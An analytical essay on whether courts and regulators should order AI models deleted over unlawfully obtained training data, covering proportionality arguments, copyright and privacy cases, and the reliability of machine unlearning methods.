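Wilf-Townsend borrows from property law to compare the hardships. When a house extends onto a neighbour's land, courts often let it stand and make the builder pay for the strip, provided that the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake. A developer who unknowingly trained on a little unlawfully obtained data is in a similar position if retraining would be very expensive and the model does the plaintiff little further harm. If the harm would continue, the judge may still order deletion, because the law favours the party whose rights were violated.

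The extent of the continuing harm in the Times case is also disputed. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. That rate may not matter under section 503(b), where the question is whether a model can reproduce an article, but it matters a good deal for the balance of hardships. The count would miss close paraphrases, though, and the Times complains mainly that readers no longer need to visit its website. The hardship to people who rely on the model weighs against deletion. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, more than a billion people use its models each week.

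The milder orders Wilf-Townsend lists include further training to change a model's behaviour, filters on its output and machine unlearning. He also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer would pay a fee each time the model produced text too similar to the plaintiff's. The fee would give the developer a reason to limit such output without a judge having to supervise its engineers. The judge would still have to decide how similar the text must be to trigger the fee, and Wilf-Townsend admits that any threshold might be arbitrary.

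By this test, the Times would probably not get GPT-4 destroyed over its own articles alone. But if Stein rejects OpenAI's fair use defence, the same reasoning could make much of the rest of the training data unlawful, because most of the people who wrote it never gave permission either. Wilf-Townsend concedes in a footnote that deletion might be justified if a developer infringed copyright in huge portions of its data, and he suggests that group lawsuits are the best way to weigh many small claims together. His argument is therefore much stronger against a single claimant than against everyone whose text OpenAI used.

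### Two replies

In her Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski objects that asking judges to value the unlawful data could undo some of the remedy's main benefits. Regulators liked deletion partly because it spared them from putting a price on privacy or on unlawfully obtained data. Wilf-Townsend lists this among deletion's advantages, but the first step of his test requires valuation.

He answers that a rough estimate will often do. Nobody needs a precise figure to see that the 1985 novel *The Cider House Rules* accounts for little of GPT-4's value, or that the Facebook data accounts for most of Cambridge Analytica's. But between these extremes, reasonable methods can give very different answers. Suppose two newspapers report the same events, and a developer would earn $10 million from a model trained on either one alone and $11 million from a model trained on both. If a newspaper's value is what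 the developer would lose by removing it, each is worth $1 million. Another method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what each newspaper adds over every order in which the developer could have acquired them. Each adds $10 million if it comes first and $1 million if it comes second, for an average of $5.5 million.

Wilf-Townsend cites research on data valuation that uses this second method, but judges have no formula for deciding which answer is legally right. The choice matters especially for news publishers, because their stories overlap heavily. Kaminski's objection is therefore serious for the middle cases. But it doesn't justify the FTC's formula, which avoids the difficulty only by treating 0.000009% and 90% alike.

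The other reply is that the penalty is meant to be severe. Hutson and Winters, the early supporters of Li's proposal, favoured strict and punitive enforcement because technology companies know far more than regulators about what they have done with people's data. Economists have long argued that penalties should exceed the harm when offenders are often not caught. If a company causes $1 million of harm and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a $10 million penalty makes its expected cost equal to the harm.

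Wilf-Townsend accepts this argument but points out that it still ties the penalty to the harm. It would justify destroying a $78 million model over the blogger's $200 only if the chance of being caught were about one in 390,000. If the penalty far exceeds what the harm and the chance of being caught justify, companies will avoid useful projects as well as unlawful ones.

The deterrence argument is also weaker in copyright than in privacy. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages, normally at least $750 for each work infringed. If the publishers proved infringement of all 10.8 million works and the court counted each article separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes the publishers' ownership of many of the articles and the per-article calculation. Still, OpenAI would take a threat of that size seriously even without the risk of losing a model. People whose personal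 data a company has misused often have no comparable claim, since courts hesitate to put a dollar value on lost privacy. Deletion therefore adds more deterrence in privacy cases, which are the cases Li proposed it for.

### A graded proposal for copyright

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, worry that a developer could get around any deletion order. The developer could train a first model on infringing text, filter its output to remove obvious copies, and train a second model on what remains. The second model might benefit from the infringing text without reproducing any recognizable part of it, and an author would have little hope of tracing the connection. If a court ordered the first model destroyed, the developer would lose little because it would still have the second.

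Mukherjee and Chang propose to adapt the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which in criminal cases excludes evidence the police found through an illegal search. If a court held that a model's training infringed copyright, it would presume that any later model "principally derived" from that model's output or weights was tainted too. The developer could rebut this by proving that the later model had an independent, lawful origin, or by rebuilding it or verifiably removing the infringing material. Otherwise, copyright owners could sue over the later model's commercial use. Mukherjee and Chang pair the presumption with a "calibrated ladder" of remedies, limited by proportionality.

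The proposal is broader than the FTC's formula because it would reach models whose developers never used the original text. It is also narrower, because "principally derived" requires a substantial dependence that the FTC's "in whole or in part" does not. The proposal eases Kaminski's difficulty by making the developer, who has the training records, prove where a model came from. A developer with poor records would lose even if its model fell outside the rule, which is hard on small companies but gives all developers a reason to keep good records.

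Mukherjee and Chang also consider a model tainted if its developer trained it on pirated books, even where training on lawful copies would be fair use. Their rule could therefore apply to models like Anthropic's that the *Bartz* ruling left alone. The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict version of this doctrine in intellectual property law could penalize valuable products that do not themselves infringe. Mukherjee and Chang cite his warning and respond that their presumption is rebuttable and their remedies are proportionate.

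### How far the objection reaches Li

Wilf-Townsend directs his criticism at the FTC's wording and at private litigants. He cites Li to support his point about excessive deterrence, because she had already conceded that deletion might hurt smaller companies and chill innovation. His argument does little to weaken her first claim, that deletion is a useful tool for regulators, since an agency applying his test could still have ordered deletion in all three cases she discussed.

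The objection that deletion is disproportionate applies much more strongly to Li's proposal for an individual right. Suppose a million people's photographs went into a face recognition model worth $50 million, and each photograph contributed about equally. One person's share of the value is $50, but a right to have the whole model deleted would let that person demand up to $50 million. If the company paid, 999,999 others could still make the same threat. As the model improved, each person could demand more, despite having suffered no additional harm.

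A legislature could avoid this by letting people enforce the right only as a group, or only where unlawful data accounted for most of the model's value. It could also give each person a right to have the influence of their own data removed from the model, and allow deletion of the model only when the company could not remove that influence.

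## Whether machine unlearning can replace deletion

A law that treated deletion as a last resort would rely on machine unlearning. Jevan Hutson favoured strict and punitive enforcement when he took up Li's proposal with Ben Winters, but he now recommends a rule of this kind. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) suggests settlements that require a company to remove the unlawful data's influence where feasible and otherwise to delete the model. It credits Li with introducing deletion as a remedy and presents unlearning as a way to make that remedy less drastic. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel noted in *Machine Unlearning* that unlearning had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions.

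### Four acts under one name

In the abstract of her article, Li described algorithmic destruction as "also known as algorithmic disgorgement or machine unlearning". Wilf-Townsend gives disgorgement and destruction as other names for model deletion, but not unlearning. He has good reason to leave it out. Everalbum, for example, could have dealt with its face recognition model in four ways:

- destroy it, so that the app stopped grouping anyone's pictures
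- train a new model without the unlawful photos
- adjust the existing weights to cancel the photos' influence
- leave the weights alone and program the app never to label those users' faces, while keeping everything the model had learned from them

Destroying a model and retraining it are similar remedies, because an order to destroy a model doesn't usually forbid the company to train another on lawful data. The main difference is whether the company may keep running the old model in the meantime. Adjusting the model's weights instead of retraining it can save most of the training cost, but then the company can't easily prove that the unlawfully obtained data no longer influences the model.

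Loose use of the terms can mislead readers. Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* explains "Algorithmic Destruction or Machine Unlearning" as the selective removal of data points from a trained model, which suggests that a company ordered to destroy a model can keep it. *AI Model Disgorgement*, by four computer scientists at Amazon Web Services (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), adds to the confusion by using the FTC's word "disgorgement" for methods that mostly leave the company with a working model.

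Li's abstract clearly defines destruction as the deletion of models, but it also treats unlearning as a synonym for destruction. This hides the choice between destroying a model and repairing it, which matters most to people who find deletion too harsh. The technical papers object to exaggerated claims about unlearning in general, not to Li's use of the term.

### Certain and probabilistic removal

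Achille and colleagues distinguish methods that guarantee that particular data did not affect a model from methods that only make any remaining effect very small or very unlikely. Retraining from scratch without that data gives certainty, but it is expensive and produces a model that may behave differently enough to break products built on the old one. In the earlier tutoring company example, the correction *d* fits the developer's original weights *w* and would probably not fit the retrained ones.

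A cheaper route to certainty is to divide the data before training. Suppose a company splits its records into 20 equal parts, trains a separate sub-model on each, and averages their answers:

*f*(*x*) = [*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*₂₀(*x*)] / 20

If all the unlawful records lie in part 7, the company can drop *f*₇ and average the other 19, with no retraining. It could also retrain *f*₇ on the lawful records in its part, at about 5% of the original training cost. But suppose 50 unlawful records are scattered at random. The chance that a given part contains none of them is (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, so the expected number of affected sub-models is:

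20 × (1 − 0.077) ≈ 18

The company would then have to retrain about 92% of the system.

The method therefore works best when the company can guess which data might turn out to be unlawful. It can put messages bought from a broker in a separate part, but it can't predict which users will close their accounts. Achille and colleagues also warn that sub-models trained on small or uniform parts are weaker. In the image classification tests they report, dividing the data reduced the work of meeting a forgetting request to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the system made more errors than a model trained on all the data together. A company must also choose this design before training, so it can't use the method on a model already trained in the usual way.

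Engineers can estimate how much each training example influenced such a model's weights and try to cancel that influence. Achille and colleagues say these estimates fail for large networks.

Another option, differential privacy, adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example in advance. If someone tests the model for a particular person's data and accepts a false alarm rate of α, the chance of correctly detecting that data is at most *e*^ε α + δ, where ε and δ are small numbers the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and α = 5%, the limit is 5.5%, compared with 5% for random guessing. For a group of *k* people, however, *kε* replaces ε. With 30 people the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees the group any protection.

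Differential privacy therefore suits the individual right Li suggested better than the orders she studied. It could make one person's influence on a model negligible, but it would guarantee almost nothing about the combined influence of the thousands of users covered by an order like Everalbum's. Dividing the data suits such orders better because it lets a developer remove a whole source at once.

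Achille and colleagues also discuss training a model on synthetic data that resembles the original data without closely matching any item in it. In their test on pictures of flowers, a model trained this way was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. If the method improved, it would raise Mukherjee and Chang's concern that training on another model's filtered output is a way to launder infringing material.

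### What a retrained model can still produce

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, argues that removing data from a model and suppressing the model's outputs are different goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model that wasn't trained on a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned how phone numbers look. The image generator CommonCanvas can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse even though its developers used only openly licensed pictures, which included people's own photos of the character.

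The same thing can happen with private facts. Suppose a company retrains a model without one woman's medical records but keeps those of many similar patients. If a user types in her age, address and other details, the model may still correctly infer her illness from patterns it learned from the other patients' records.

This objection applies to deleting the model as well as to unlearning. A company that destroyed its model and built another from the remaining records would still be able to infer her illness. Li was right that deleting data does not end the harm a model can do, but removing that data's algorithmic shadow does not end it either if other people's data supports the same inference. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may still be enough when the complaint is that the company used her records without consent.

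A company also has to find a person's data before it can remove it. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos with that person in the background. Search tools will miss some pictures, and removing every doubtful one would affect other people's data.

Developers can use output filters without finding the training data, but a filter needs information about what it blocks. If a filter stops a system from drawing Spiderman, the system as a whole still holds information about Spiderman. Filters also miss some outputs they should block and block some harmless ones, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't make other people use its filter. The EU's Court of Justice set some precedent for suppression in 2019, when it let Google hide search results without deleting the underlying data. Hutson and colleagues still conclude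 that filters do not satisfy a legal duty to erase.

### Tests of whether unlearned material comes back

To check whether a model has lost information or only stopped outputting it, researchers train the unlearned model a little more and measure how much of it returns. The survey *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which training on related but harmless text restored knowledge that had supposedly been removed. It concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

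*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test of unlearning on Llama 2, an openly available language model, using a benchmark about made-up authors. The researchers made the model unlearn some of the authors, then trained it on the same material again. Models quickly regained the material after unlearning with three common methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training step to raise the error on the unwanted text. The researchers' own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as full retraining. The comparison with full retraining is important because even a model that had never seen the material would learn it from such a test, only more slowly.

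*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 11 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. After modest further training, a version treated with an unlearning method called RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A regulator who looked only at how much accuracy a model regained could mistake this damage for successful unlearning.

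Other results are more encouraging. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. Since the retraining did not cover those topics, most of the knowledge seems to have been removed. A competing method designed to resist such recovery did much worse, with accuracy on the forgotten material rising to 58% after further training. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles both pictures and text was retrained on 20% of the forgotten visual data, and its accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

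The best results come from researchers testing their own methods, on language models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A court would require removing the influence of particular data, but much of the testing concerns removing a capability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two tasks in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A model can retain such a capability even if no unlawful record ever influenced it. None of these experiments tested whether the influence of users' photos had been removed from a face recognition network.

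Unlearning can also create a privacy risk. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an attacker compared a model before and after unlearning to work out whose data the company had removed. Anyone who had kept a copy of the old model could do this, so a person who asked a company to remove her data might reveal that the company once had it.

### Whether a later repair undoes the wrong

Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, examined unlearning as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They found considerable gaps between the law's requirements and current methods, and urged researchers to close them. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) replied in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that even perfect unlearning would not remove a developer's liability for unlawful training.

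Utsunomiya and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a repaired model gives every possible output with the same probability as a model retrained without the infringing data. The developer still copied the works when it downloaded them and again when it trained on them, so the infringement was complete before the repair began. Similarly, a developer that scraped a website in breach of its terms has already broken the contract. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property, who may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft.

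The argument is sound if the copying was unlawful, which is disputed in many of these cases. Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* supports the argument for pirated books but not for training itself. The comparison with theft also shows that liability and remedy are separate questions. If returning the property can reduce a thief's punishment, effective unlearning could persuade a judge to let a developer pay damages instead of destroying its model.

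Utsunomiya and colleagues add that a model's weights may be an unlawful copy even if a filter hides the text. This is a good argument against filters, but a weaker one against the perfect unlearning their paper assumes, because no prompt would then draw the text out more easily than from a model never trained on it. Someone might still be able to recover the text by other means, such as further training.

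They would rather have the developer return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training reached the unlawful data, and retrain from there. Nee, a privacy lawyer, also discusses checkpoints in *Privacy engineering for AI machine learning* as one of the unlearning methods that could address the risk of a deletion order. Returning to a checkpoint ensures that the unlawful data no longer affects the model, and it requires little retraining if that data came in at the end. But if 50 unlawful records are scattered at random through the training run, the first will on average appear about 2% of the way through, so the company must repeat the other 98%. Like any other unlearning method, returning to a checkpoint also happens after the original copying and doesn't make it lawful.

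### Which purpose each method serves

Supporters of model deletion want it to stop the disclosure of personal data, take away unlawful gains and deter other companies. The alternatives serve these purposes to different degrees:

| Method | Stops disclosure | Takes away the gain | Deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the model | Yes, if no copies survive | Yes, often with much lawful value | Strongly |
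| Retraining without the data | Yes, except for inferences from other data | Mostly, but not the head start | According to the cost of retraining |
| Adjusting the weights | Partly, and hard to verify | Uncertain | Weakly if cheap |
| Filtering outputs | Only while the filter works | No | Hardly at all |

The head start is the advantage of reaching the market sooner. Suppose unlawfully obtained data lets a company release a product six months early and earn $2 million a month. If the company later removes the data's influence without interrupting the service, it keeps the $12 million and the customers. Destroying the model would not recover the $12 million either, but it would interrupt the service and give competitors time to catch up. Under *AMG Capital*, the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to demand the money.

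Better unlearning would weaken deterrence. If removing a dataset cost 0.3% of GPT-4's estimated $78 million training cost, the company would pay $234,000. A company facing a licence fee of several million dollars might then take the data and pay for removal only if it were caught. Utsunomiya and colleagues call this a moral hazard and cite the Everalbum order as an example of the stronger remedy they think necessary. Fines could restore the deterrent, as statutory damages already do in copyright, but the FTC often can't impose them for a first privacy violation.

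But full retraining can be as disproportionate as destruction. In the Shakespeare example, OpenAI would have to pay roughly the original training cost again. The narrower remedies that Wilf-Townsend prefers help a large developer only if unlearning costs much less than retraining and a judge can trust the result.

### Li's case with and without reliable unlearning

Even if unlearning becomes reliable, Li will still be right that deleting data is not enough, because the company will also have to change the model. But it will no longer have to destroy the model to protect the people whose data it used. Her proposed individual right would be much easier to defend if it covered only the influence of a person's own data, since one person's claim would not threaten the whole model. The case for destruction would then rest on taking away unlawful gains and on deterrence, which were already the FTC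 commissioners' main reasons.

If unlearning stays unreliable, Li has a stronger case that regulators need a remedy against models, since the alternatives are to leave the data's influence in place or retrain the model. But the individual right becomes harder to defend, because a single request could require retraining the whole model.

The need for unlearning depends largely on the model's size. A company can probably afford to retrain a small, specialised model like those in Li's three cases, so it has little need for unlearning. Retraining a large language model may cost tens of millions of dollars. Unlearning methods are cheaper, but the tests so far give a judge little reason to trust them.
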